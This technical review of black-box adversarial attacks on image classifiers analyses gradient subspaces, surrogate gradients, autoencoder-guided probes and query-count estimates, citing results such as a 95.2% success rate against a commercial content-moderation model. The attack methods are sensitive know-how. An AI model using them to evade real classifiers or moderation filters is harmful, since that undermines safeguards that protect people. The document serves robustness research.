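Training updates are sums of training images, so they cannot change the weights along directions in which the images have no component. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every image, so without weight decay the weights attached to them keep their random initial values.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences when all data lie in a subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$. They train only the first layer, starting from Gaussian weights with variance $1/d$, and fix the output weights at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. At an input in $P$ where $r$ of the $m$ units are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $P$ has length at least

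$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. The proof adds up the active units' original random weights. The expected squared length is about $r\ell/(md)$, and the factor of 2 allows for random variation.

Melamed and colleagues find that 216 principal components contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in that subspace, $\ell$ would be 2,856. With half the units active, the perpendicular part of the gradient would typically have length 0.68, and the theorem would guarantee a length of at least 0.48. A gradient of this size makes the network fragile, because inputs usually have length of order $\sqrt d$ and the network's scores are usually of order 1 or somewhat more.

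The part of the gradient perpendicular to $P$ consists of random vectors from up to $\ell$ dimensions, which makes a small shared subspace less likely. But the vectors are the same for all inputs, and only the set of active units changes. If two inputs each activate an independent half of the units, the perpendicular parts of their gradients have a cosine of about 0.5. Melamed and colleagues prove that moving along a single direction perpendicular to $P$ can change the class of any input in $P$, with a step length that depends on the input's score. Their proof requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units for $\ell=2{,}856$ and $d=3{,}072$.

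An attacker with a surrogate would gain nothing from this shared direction, because it comes from the network's own initial weights. In two networks with independent initial weights, the perpendicular parts would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 for $\ell=2{,}856$. By contrast, the vector $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ in Frei and colleagues' theorem is the same for all networks trained on the same kind of data. Comparing the gradient subspaces of two networks that differ only in their initial weights would therefore help separate the effect of the data from what remains of the initialisation.

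Smaller initial weights shrink the perpendicular part in proportion. Weight decay with strength $\lambda$ multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step of size $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, common values for image networks, 100,000 steps would reduce its length to 0.7% of the original. In Melamed and colleagues' experiments with three-layer networks, including one on MNIST images projected to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary farther from the data in perpendicular directions but made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace.

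These random components can coexist with the KKT conditions, under which every row of $W$ is a sum of training images, because the conditions describe the limit of infinite training, where the learned part has grown so large that the initial weights no longer matter. Training may end far from that limit, since Li and colleagues note that the distance to it can shrink as slowly as $1/\log t$ with training time $t$. After ordinary training without weight decay, the weights may therefore still contain both the learned and random parts. The correlations that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report for the tabular datasets do not show how large the random part is, because they subtracted the initial weights before computing $W^\top W$ and started the first layer near zero.

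### Convolutional networks and transformers

The theorems about clusters and data subspaces cover two-layer fully connected networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* describes the ansatz as holding across depths and architecture types, based on observation rather than proof. Two features of image networks make it hard to extend the first-layer argument to them.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position. Its matrix $W$ has a row for each filter at each position, and the row space is usually all of pixel space. If we ignore the image's edges, $W^\top W$ acts the same way at every position, so for grey images its eigenvectors are wave patterns of different frequencies. Even a single 3×3 smoothing filter, with weights proportional to 1, 2, 1 in each direction, gives the squared singular values a participation ratio of 271 on a 32×32 grey image, which has 1,024 pixels.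 A first layer of this kind can favour low frequencies, but it can't concentrate the gradients on a handful of directions.

Vision transformers have a similar constraint. ViT-Base with 16×16 patches divides a 224×224 colour image into 196 patches of 768 values and multiplies each patch by the same matrix. If that matrix had an effective rank of 100, the first layer's weights would cover about 19,600 of the image's 150,528 dimensions. A rank of 1 would still leave 196 dimensions, one for each patch.

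If the gradients of these networks share fewer directions than that, the later layers must cause this through $\beta(x)$. The fragile network with perpendicular weights shows this is possible, since its gradients share a direction even though its first layer has a flat spectrum. Li and colleagues' results with ResNet18 make some kind of averaging in deep networks plausible. But neither the theorems nor these experiments predict how many directions the gradients of a deep network share or how much of their squared length those directions contain.

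## Black-box attacks that search a gradient subspace

An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradients needs another source of search directions. Published attacks take them from images, from a surrogate's gradient at the image under attack, or from a surrogate's gradients at many other images. Unlike attacks that recompute a surrogate's gradient at each image, attacks that use the same directions for every image rely on gradients at different images sharing a subspace.

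### Groups of pixels and principal components

Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, estimate the gradient for many pixel values at once. They split the $d$ values at random into groups of size $b$. For a group $S$, let $v$ be the vector with ones in $S$ and zeros elsewhere. Every value in the group then gets the same estimate,

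$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2hb}\qquad\text{for all } j\in S,$$

which is approximately the average derivative over the group. This takes two queries per group, or $2d/b$ in total instead of $2d$.

Together, the estimates give the projection of the gradient onto $d/b$ perpendicular directions. Because the groups are random, the expected squared cosine with the true gradient is about $1/b$, the same as for an equal number of random directions. The exception is the gradient's component along the uniform grey direction, which every grouping captures in full. Random grouping therefore makes almost no use of structure in the gradients. It works on CIFAR-10 because the images have only 3,072 dimensions. Groups of eight require 768 queries and give a cosine of about 0.35, whereas the same number of queries on a 224×224 colour image gives about 0.05.

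Their second method measures slopes along the top $k$ principal components $u_i$ of a set of images that resembles the training data, and estimates the gradient $g$ as $\sum_i(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$. This assumes that the classifier responds mainly to directions in which images vary, but Cui and colleagues point out that this need not hold.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, single-step untargeted attacks with these methods succeeded on close to 90% of images with 200 to 800 queries, and iterative attacks succeeded on nearly all images with around 8,000. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that ZOO needed about 1.5 million queries per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10 for similar success. They also attacked the company Clarifai's content-moderation models and succeeded on 95.2% of the images they chose, with around 200 queries each.

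### Surrogate gradients as search directions

In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) first ran the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues with search directions from a random $m$-dimensional subspace. They attacked a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with at most 2,000 queries per image. The failure rate barely changed once $m$ exceeded 500. At $m=2{,}000$ it was about 10%, comparable to a search in all 3,072 dimensions. They took this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image. But a random direction in a random subspace is also a random direction in the full space, so the restriction should make little difference until the attack has searched much of the subspace. At two queries per direction, the attack could try only 1,000 directions per image.

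Their main attack uses surrogate gradients instead. It keeps a running estimate $g$ of the target's gradient. At each step it picks one of several surrogates at random, computes that surrogate's gradient $u$ at the current image, and forms two candidates, $g+\tau u$ and $g-\tau u$. After scaling these to unit vectors $g_+$ and $g_-$, it queries the target once along each and updates

$$g\leftarrow g+\eta\,\frac{L(x+\delta g_+,y)-L(x+\delta g_-,y)}{\tau\delta}\,u .$$

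The image then moves a small step along the sign of $g$. On the first step $g$ is zero, so the two queries measure the slope along $u$. On later steps, they determine how far to turn $g$ towards or away from the surrogate's gradient. To get more than one direction from each surrogate, the attack randomly switches off some of the surrogate's hidden units and layers (dropout).

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images per data set, with a limit of 10,000 queries and ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were AlexNet and four VGG networks, trained on only 2,000 images that the target had not seen. For ImageNet they used three ResNets trained on 75,000 images. The table gives mean and median queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

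| Target | Natural evolution strategies | Bandit attack | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 1,882 / 1,300 (96.5%) | 713 / 266 (98.8%) | 392 / 60 (99.7%) |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 1,032 / 800 (100%) | 373 / 128 (100%) | 250 / 58 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 1,571 / 1,300 (94.9%) | 1,160 / 610 (98.8%) | 555 / 184 (99.3%) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1,427 / 800 (80.7%) | 887 / 222 (95.8%) | 462 / 96 (98.9%) |
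| ImageNet, PNAS-Net | 2,182 / 1,300 (61.5%) | 1,437 / 552 (87.9%) | 680 / 160 (95.8%) |
| ImageNet, SENet | 1,759 / 900 (82.1%) | 1,055 / 300 (93.6%) | 456 / 66 (98.1%) |

The median number of queries falls more than the mean, so the surrogates help most on images that are already fairly easy to attack. The number of surrogates matters little. With VGG-19 as the only surrogate, the attack on the wide residual network took a mean of 400 queries and succeeded 99.4% of the time. Combining the gradients of all five surrogates at every step, instead of picking one, took a mean of 389. The name "Subspace Attack" is a little misleading, since most of the benefit comes from having one good direction at the current image.

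### Weighting a surrogate by its cosine

How far should an attacker trust a surrogate? Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, work out the best weight for a surrogate gradient from its cosine with the true gradient. Their method, P-RGF, starts from an ordinary estimator that averages one-sided finite differences along $q$ random unit vectors $u_i$:

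$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q\frac{L(x+hu_i,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\,u_i .$$

P-RGF biases these vectors towards the surrogate's unit gradient $v$. If $r_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$, the probes are

$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i ,$$

with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be the cosine between $v$ and the true gradient (if it is negative, the attacker reverses $v$). The weight that minimises the expected squared error, after the best rescaling of $\hat g$, is

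$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & c^2\le\dfrac{1}{d+2q-2}\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-c^2)\left(c^2(d+2q-2)-1\right)}{2c^2dq-c^4d(d+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between}\\[2ex] 1 & c^2\ge\dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}.\end{cases}$$

In high dimensions, a surrogate's gradient can be more useful than random probes even when it is poorly aligned with the true gradient. For Inception-v3, with $d=268{,}203$ input dimensions and $q=50$ queries per estimate, P-RGF gives the surrogate's gradient a weight of 1 once its cosine similarity with the true gradient exceeds 0.019. P-RGF then returns the surrogate's gradient as its estimate and skips the random probes.

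Below this threshold, mixing helps only slightly. At $c=0.01$, the surrogate alone has a cosine of 0.01 with the true gradient, fifty random probes alone give about 0.0137, and the optimal mixture gives about 0.0146. Using one extra probe to measure the slope along $v$ separately, then projecting the gradient onto $v$ and fifty random directions perpendicular to it, would give about 0.0169.

The attacker doesn't know $c$ but can estimate it cheaply. One finite difference gives the slope $g\cdot v$. For the gradient's length, Cheng and colleagues measure slopes along ten random unit vectors $w_1,\dots,w_{10}$ and use

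$$\|g\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(g\cdot w_j)^2},$$

which has a typical relative error of about 22%. They repeat this only every ten steps because the length changes slowly.

They attacked three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The ℓ2 budget was large. For Inception-v3 it was about 16.4, enough to change every pixel value by about eight steps out of 255. In a second version, the random probes came from a fixed 7,500-dimensional subspace of images made from a 50×50 grid of uniform tiles, with three colour channels. The table gives success rates and mean queries over successful attacks.

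| Target | Random probes | P-RGF | Random probes, tiles | P-RGF, tiles | Bandit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 98.1%, 745 | 99.1%, 910 | 99.1%, 649 | 97.2%, 874 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 331 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.8%, 250 | 94.9%, 278 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.6%, 265 | 99.7%, 429 | 99.6%, 232 | 96.8%, 512 |

The cosine similarity between the surrogate gradient and the true gradient fell as the attack went on, and the best weight fell with it. With the weight fixed at $\lambda=0.5$, the attack on Inception-v3 took an average of 1,119 queries, compared with 745 for the adaptive weight.

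### A shared subspace compared with a surrogate gradient

The two sources of information can be compared by the squared cosine between each one's estimate and the true gradient, which is $c^2$ for a surrogate gradient. For $q$ perpendicular probes in a shared subspace it is $sq/k$, as before. The appendix of the P-RGF paper shows that independent random probes, which are not exactly perpendicular, lower this to about $sq/(k+q-1)$. With fifty such probes in the 7,500-dimensional tile subspace, the cosine is at most 0.081, even if the subspace contains the whole gradient, so any surrogate with a higher cosine is better. But if 100 directions captured half of every gradient's squared length, fifty probes in their span would give a cosine of 0.41.

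Either source can help when the other fails. Suppose the target and the surrogate both classify images by whether they lie inside a sphere, and the two centres are a tenth of a radius apart. The two gradients have a cosine of at least 0.995 at every point on the target's boundary, so the surrogate's gradient gives nearly the right direction. But $R_{\text{grad}}=d$ for inputs spread evenly around the centre, so no small fixed subspace would help.

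For the opposite case, suppose the surrogate and target models both have the form $g(Ax)$, with the same 100 perpendicular rows in $A$ but unrelated functions $g$. Their gradients at a given image typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But the surrogate's gradients at many images can span the 100-dimensional subspace that contains all of the target's gradients.

The results of Yan and colleagues are therefore evidence that different networks have similar gradients at the same image, but they provide little evidence about low rank across images. The same is true of the gain from the surrogate in P-RGF. The tile subspace, by contrast, is the same for all images, and it helped against some defences where the surrogate did not. When the target used a denoiser to clean its inputs, ordinary random probes succeeded on 50.3% of images, P-RGF on 51.4%, and random probes from the tile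 subspace on 83.7%.

### An autoencoder trained on gradients

An attacker can build one subspace for all inputs from a surrogate model's gradients at many images. *QEBA* (2020) keeps the principal components of these gradients. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* instead trains an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses its input to a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from that code. *AutoZOOM* (2018) had already used a decoder to search in fewer dimensions, but it trained its autoencoder on unlabelled data rather than gradients (*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, 2019).

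Liu and colleagues usually took 9,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and computed the gradient of DenseNet-121 at each. They also multiplied each gradient by an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the image contributed to the network's decision, to filter out noise. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct both versions, with the loss

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[(g_i-\hat g_i)^2+\alpha\,(m_i-\hat m_i)^2\right],$$

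where $m_i$ is the filtered gradient, hats mark reconstructions, and $\alpha$ here is just a weight. During an attack, they draw random codes, decode them, and use the results in place of an existing attack's random directions.

They tried this mainly with decision-based attacks. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it along the decision boundary towards the original. It estimates the boundary's direction using only the labels that the target assigns to random probes. The table gives each attack's median final ℓ2 distance, first with its usual directions and then with decoded ones (using the attribution method Grad-CAM).

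| Target | HopSkipJump | Sign-Opt | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
| CUB-200 (bird species), ResNet-50 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

For HopSkipJump on the vision transformer, the four attribution methods gave median distances between 1.07 and 1.12, so the choice of method made little difference. With a budget of 2, the transformer's accuracy under attack fell from 39% to about 20%. On CUB-200, plain HopSkipJump took about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66%, and the new version took fewer than 1,000. The score-based bandit attack improved even more, and its median distance on ImageNet fell from 10.55 to about 4.

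Liu and colleagues ran every attack until it had nearly converged. A restricted search cannot find a shorter perturbation than the best one in the full space, so the plain attacks must have ended with perturbations much longer than the shortest possible. The decoder helps the search by supplying better probes, but the improvement does not mean that the shortest perturbations lie in the decoder's range.

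The decoded directions do not form a subspace in the strict sense, because the decoder is nonlinear and its outputs lie on a curved surface that can span many more dimensions than the code has. This difference seems to matter, because when Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components of the same gradients, the attack did about as well as plain HopSkipJump. They kept 9,024 components, which is more than the 9,000 dimensions that their 9,000 gradients could span, so the components covered the whole sample. If such a subspace captured half of each target gradient's squared length, a probe's squared cosine with that gradient would be about eight times as large, on average, as for a probe in the full space. The lack of a clear gain suggests that the captured share was much smaller, or that the approximate algorithm for finding the components worked badly. In either case,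 the autoencoder's success isn't evidence that the gradients have low rank in the linear sense that $R_{\text{grad}}$ measures.

### The proof and the measurement

Liu and colleagues also present a proof and a measurement to show that adversarial perturbations have low rank. The proof approximates the logits near $x$ by linear functions. Let $w$ be the gradient of the runner-up class's logit minus that of the correct class's logit, and let $m$ now be the gap between the two logits. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is

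$$\delta^*=\frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

Since $w$ is a difference of two rows of the class-score Jacobian $J(x)$, the perturbation $\delta^*$ lies in the row space of $J(x)$. This space has at most as many dimensions as there are classes, but $\delta^*$ is a single vector and spans only one dimension. The proof concerns one input and does not compare the row spaces at different inputs.

Liu and colleagues' measurement concerns the image-matrix rank $R_{\text{img}}$. They treated each colour channel of 1,000 images as a matrix and measured how much white-box attacks changed its singular values. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% were on CUB-200.

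They also took perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack and kept only the top 20% of each one's singular values and vectors. The median norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation shortens a vector, so they presumably lengthened the truncated perturbations until they fooled the network again. If the decision boundary were flat, this 7% increase would mean that the top fifth of the singular values held about 87% of the original squared length. In a 224×224 matrix of random noise, the top fifth holds about 54%, so the perturbations do seem to be concentrated in their top singular directions.

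But each perturbation has its own singular vectors, and a 224×224 matrix of rank 45 still has 18,135 free parameters, so the measurement doesn't give an attacker a small set of directions to search. The low rank measured for these perturbations also doesn't follow from the proof of the Jacobian bound. For example, if a two-class linear classifier has a $w$ that forms a diagonal line when viewed as an image, its Jacobian has rank at most 2, but its shortest perturbation has image-matrix rank 224. Liu and colleagues overlook this when they cite the Jacobian bound as a reason to store perturbations as products of two thin matrices during adversarial training.

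They suggest that the attack worked so well on CUB-200 because perturbations there have a lower rank, which they attribute to the data set's narrow subject. However, Stanford Cars has an equally narrow subject, and HopSkipJump improved least on that data set.

### When surrogate and target differ

Subspace Attack's performance depends heavily on the surrogates' training data. Without dropout, the attack on the wide residual network needed a mean of 59 queries and succeeded on 98.6% of images when the surrogates were trained on the target's own 50,000 training images. With 10,000 other images, the mean rose to 239 queries and the success rate fell to 96.8%. With 2,000 images, the mean was 519 and the success rate 90.4%. Strong dropout raised the success rate to at least 99.7% in all three cases, but nearly doubled the mean for the surrogates trained on 50,000 images, to 111 queries.

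An attacker would seldom have the target model's training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, find that many studies of transfer attacks assume the attacker knows this data or the number of classes, and that this inflates the measured success. Yan and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their main results by using separate images for their surrogates, but those images had the same classes as the target's training data.

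The surrogate's usefulness also appears to depend on architecture. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, P-RGF reduced the mean number of queries by 61% for ResNet-50, 56% for VGG-16 and 43% for Inception-v3. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) reports that transfer success depends on the pair of models, and that P-RGF works better when its prior comes from a stronger transfer attack.

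The autoencoder attack is less sensitive to such differences. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on bird photographs. Plain HopSkipJump ended at a median distance of 1.81, and a decoder trained on gradients at ImageNet images reduced this to 0.58. The median was 0.64 when the decoder was trained with Caltech-101, another collection of varied objects, 0.75 with photographs of faces, and 0.79 with photographs of cars. Changing the reference model also had a modest effect. Against a vision transformer, the plain attack ended at 1.63, compared with 1.24 when the reference model was ResNet-50, 1.32 with DenseNet-121 and 1.43 with Inception-v3.

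Gradients at photographs of faces thus gave about 86% of the improvement that ImageNet gave on birds. The decoder must have learned something very general, perhaps little more than that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Its architecture also encourages this similarity, because it doubles the image's width and height four times between code and output. A decoder with random weights, or one trained on images instead of gradients, would have been a useful control. Yan and colleagues cite results for a small CIFAR-10 network in which AutoZOOM needed 345 queries on average with a trained decoder and 835 with bilinear resizing. Training can therefore add something beyond smoothness even when it doesn't use gradients.

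Both kinds of attack also worked against adversarially trained targets when the surrogates had ordinary training. Subspace Attack succeeded on 97.4% of images against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, with a mean of 607 queries, compared with 462 for the standard model. The decoder reduced HopSkipJump's median distance from 2.95 to 0.88 on a bird classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. This is a weak test, because that classifier was hardly more robust than the standard one, on which the distance fell from 2.64 to 0.82.

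An attack can also work without an explicit subspace. In *GRAPE*, Suwandi and Yin (2026) fit a Gaussian process to the results of past queries near the current image. This statistical model predicts a function's values and slopes, with a measure of uncertainty. Suwandi and Yin report an average speedup of 5.4 times over their baselines on black-box attacks. They also warn that methods restricted to a low-dimensional subspace can perform worse when the assumed structure is wrong.

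## How much of the query saving low rank explains

An attacker with only query access needs fewer queries when many images share a gradient subspace, and also when the perturbation budget is much larger than the distance to the decision boundary. Published query counts combine the two effects. A short calculation, which is this reference's own and not a published result, separates them for a classifier that is linear near the image.

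### Counting directions for a linear classifier

A step of length $\varepsilon$ crosses a flat boundary at distance $\rho$ if its cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha=\rho/\varepsilon$. Suppose the attacker measures the slope along $q$ random orthonormal directions and steps along the combined estimate. The expected squared cosine is $q/d$, and setting it equal to $\alpha^2$ gives

$$q\approx\alpha^2d .$$

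If she draws the directions from a $k$-dimensional subspace with captured share $s$, the expected squared cosine is $sq/k$, and she needs

$$q\approx\frac{\alpha^2k}{s},\qquad\text{provided } s\ge\alpha^2 .$$

The condition is necessary because measuring all $k$ directions gives a cosine of only $\sqrt s$. The subspace therefore reduces the number of directions by a factor of $sd/k$, which is 1 for a random subspace.

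For $d=150{,}528$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the attacker needs 376 directions if she uses no structure. She needs only 10 if she uses a 1,000-dimensional subspace that captures a quarter of the gradient's squared length. In both cases she must combine the slopes along these directions, because a single random direction almost never reaches a cosine of 0.05 with the gradient.

For a linear classifier, $1/\alpha^2$ is also the per-input adversarial dimension $N_\perp$, which is 400 in this example. The estimate can therefore be written as

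$$q\approx d\cdot\frac{1}{N_\perp}\cdot\frac{k}{sd},$$

so the two savings multiply. The spare budget takes the attacker from 150,528 directions to 376, and the subspace takes her from 376 to 10. Only the second saving requires gradients at different images to have anything in common.

An attacker who knew the eigenvectors of $M$ and their order could do better than drawing random directions from their span. She would measure the gradient along each eigenvector, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue, and stop once those measured contained a share $\alpha^2$ of the gradient's squared length, which is 0.25% in the example. If the leading eigenvector alone contained that share for a typical gradient, that one direction with the right sign would be enough, and it would be a universal perturbation for images that need the same sign.

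An $\alpha$ of 0.05 is realistic. Liu and colleagues' 2019 paper on decision-based attacks lists the median squared perturbations that white-box attacks needed on 50 ImageNet images. For the best of these attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1, $\rho$ is about 0.18 for VGG-19, 0.16 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for Inception-v3. With a budget of 4, $\alpha$ is 0.046, 0.040 and 0.074, and $\alpha^2d$ is 314, 242 and 1,461 directions.

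Natural evolution strategies, which probe at random without any prior, needed more queries than estimated. In the ℓ2 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, they averaged 2,938 queries on Inception-v3 and 2,193 on ResNet-50, which are two and nine times the respective estimates if the budget was close to 4. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. The number of directions grows with $\rho^2$, so a few distant images can dominate the mean. Zheng and colleagues found that distant images need more queries across attacks. This fits the growth with $\rho^2$ but does not help to detect low rank, because $\alpha^2k/s$ also grows with $\rho^2$.

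### Where the estimate fails

Even slight curvature of the boundary matters. At $\alpha=0.05$, a boundary with a radius of curvature of $200\rho$ departs from a flat one by about $\rho$ over the length of the step. If the boundary curves towards the image more tightly than that, the attacker can succeed with a much lower cosine, and if it curves away, she may not reach the other class at all.

Noise in the scores makes a subspace more valuable. Let each measured slope carry an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The number of directions rises to

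$$q\approx\frac{\alpha^2k}{s}\left(1+\frac{k\,\sigma^2}{s\,\|g\|^2}\right),$$

where $k=d$ and $s=1$ describe the full space. When the noise dominates, the cost grows with the square of $k/s$, so the saving approaches $(sd/k)^2$. The reason is that slopes inside a good subspace are steeper on average and so stand out better.

Label-only answers cost surprisingly little for an attacker who is already at the boundary. Each probe there returns the sign of the slope. *QEBA* (2020) proves that, for small orthonormal probes on a smooth boundary, the expected cosine is

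$$c_k\sqrt{\frac{sq}{k}},$$

with $c_k$ between $2/\pi$ and 1. In high dimensions $c_k$ is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, so discarding the size of the slope raises the number of directions by a factor of only $\pi/2$. The harder problem is that the attacker's boundary point may be far from the image, where the boundary has a different orientation.

The 2019 attack by Liu and colleagues shows how large this error can be. With 10,000 labels and no subspace, the linear estimate predicts a final perturbation of 4.9 boundary distances for VGG-19 and ResNet-50 and 6.5 for Inception-v3. The attack's actual median perturbations were about 7, 25 and 28 times as long as the best white-box ones.

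Under an ℓ∞ budget, the choice of basis matters even if the gradients have no structure. Let $\alpha$ now be the ratio of ℓ∞ distances, and suppose that the gradient's entries resemble Gaussian noise. An attacker who combines the slopes along dense random patterns and then shifts every pixel value by the sign of the result still needs about $\alpha^2d$ directions. An attacker who tests $q$ single pixel values and moves each by the full budget gets only a fraction $q/d$ of the best possible effect, and so needs to test $\alpha d$ of them. For $\alpha=0.05$, the first attacker needs about 376 directions and the second needs 7,526. So if an ℓ∞ attack improves when it replaces single pixels with larger patterns, that is weak evidence of structure in the gradients.

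In an exactly linear model, small perpendicular steps add up to the same vector as one large step at the end, provided each step is proportional to the slope along its direction. In a real network, the gradient changes along the way, so older measurements become less useful.

Many attacks also use steps of fixed length and stop as soon as the class changes. In the linear model, the number of steps is then proportional to $\sqrt{k/s}$ instead of $k/s$. Compared with searching the full space, a subspace with $sd/k=4$ halves the number of steps and shortens the perturbation by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the benefit is larger than the query count alone shows.

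### Random pixels and low frequencies

SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), is close to a pure test of random probing. It fixes an orthonormal basis and draws vectors from it in random order. For each vector, it adds 0.2 times the vector to the image and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next vector. The accepted steps are perpendicular, so $T$ of them give a perturbation of length exactly $0.2\sqrt T$.

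The attack was run only on ResNet-50s, using two bases. In the pixel basis, each step changes one colour value of one pixel. The other basis comes from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. In this basis, the attack starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds more if it uses those up.

| Attack | Basis | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean ℓ2 length |
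|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Low frequencies | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Pixels | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Low frequencies | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Pixels | 100% | 322 | 297 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Low frequencies | 100% | 353 | 312 | 2.21 |

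The figure 1,665 is thus a mean number of queries. Dohmatob and colleagues mistakenly quote it as the number of coordinates that SimBA perturbs. A perturbation of length 3.98 made of steps of 0.2 changes about 396 coordinates, or 0.26% of the total.

Those 396 steps allow a check of the linear estimate. If the gradient's entries resemble Gaussian noise, a step of 0.2 along one pixel value, taken with the better sign, brings the image closer to a flat boundary by $0.2\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sqrt d$ on average. For $d=150{,}528$, 396 steps add up to 0.163. The white-box attacks give $\rho=0.160$ for ResNet-50. The close agreement must be partly luck, since the two papers used different images and one figure comes from a mean and the other from a median. Still, an unstructured gradient and a large budget are enough to explain why changing a few hundred random pixel values can fool the network.

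SimBA uses more queries than steps because many directions take two queries, and some don't lower the score with either sign. If the score were a linear function of the input, one of the two signs would always lower it. Guo and colleagues found that one did for 73% of pixel directions on ResNet-50 and 98% of low-frequency directions. The low-frequency slopes were also steeper on average, so curvature and other disturbances presumably reverse them less often.

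Low frequencies gave a modest gain on ImageNet, reducing the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6 for untargeted attacks and 1.4 for targeted ones. SimBA uses fixed steps, so some of the gain appears as shorter perturbations. Under the linear model, the perturbation length is proportional to $(k/s)^{1/4}$, so the fourth power of the ratio of the full-space length to the low-frequency length gives $sd/k$, which is 2.9 for untargeted attacks and 3.4 for targeted ones. If the lowest eighth of the frequencies contains an eighth of the directions, it captures about 36% to 42% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 12.5% for a random subspace of the same size.

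In the targeted setting, however, the low-frequency attack failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, whereas the pixel version succeeded on all of them. This may be because a few gradients have very little of their length at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, low frequencies were no better than pixels, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of dimensions. The lengths there imply an $sd/k$ of about 0.7, so low-frequency directions seem to capture no more than their proportional share on that network.

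### Three bases of equal size

*QEBA* comes closest to a direct test of low rank, because it compares subspaces that have the same dimension but were constructed in different ways. The attack is a targeted version of HopSkipJump that starts from an image of the target class and draws its probes from a subspace. It queries 100 labels for each estimate of the boundary's direction.

All three subspaces have 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of $d$. One consists of 56×56 colour images enlarged by interpolation, and another of low-frequency cosine patterns. The third contains the leading principal components of gradients at many images, averaged over five surrogate networks. The table gives the share of 50 ImageNet image pairs on which the attack on a ResNet-18 reached each of two mean squared error thresholds, which correspond to ℓ2 lengths of about 12.3 and 3.9.

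| Threshold | Queries | Full space | Interpolation | Low frequencies | Gradient components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces beat the full space, but the gradient components were never clearly better than the two smooth bases. With 50 pairs, a difference of 6 points is only three images, so small differences mean little. In the one sizeable gap, the gradient components did worse, at 20% against 30% and 32% for the smooth bases.

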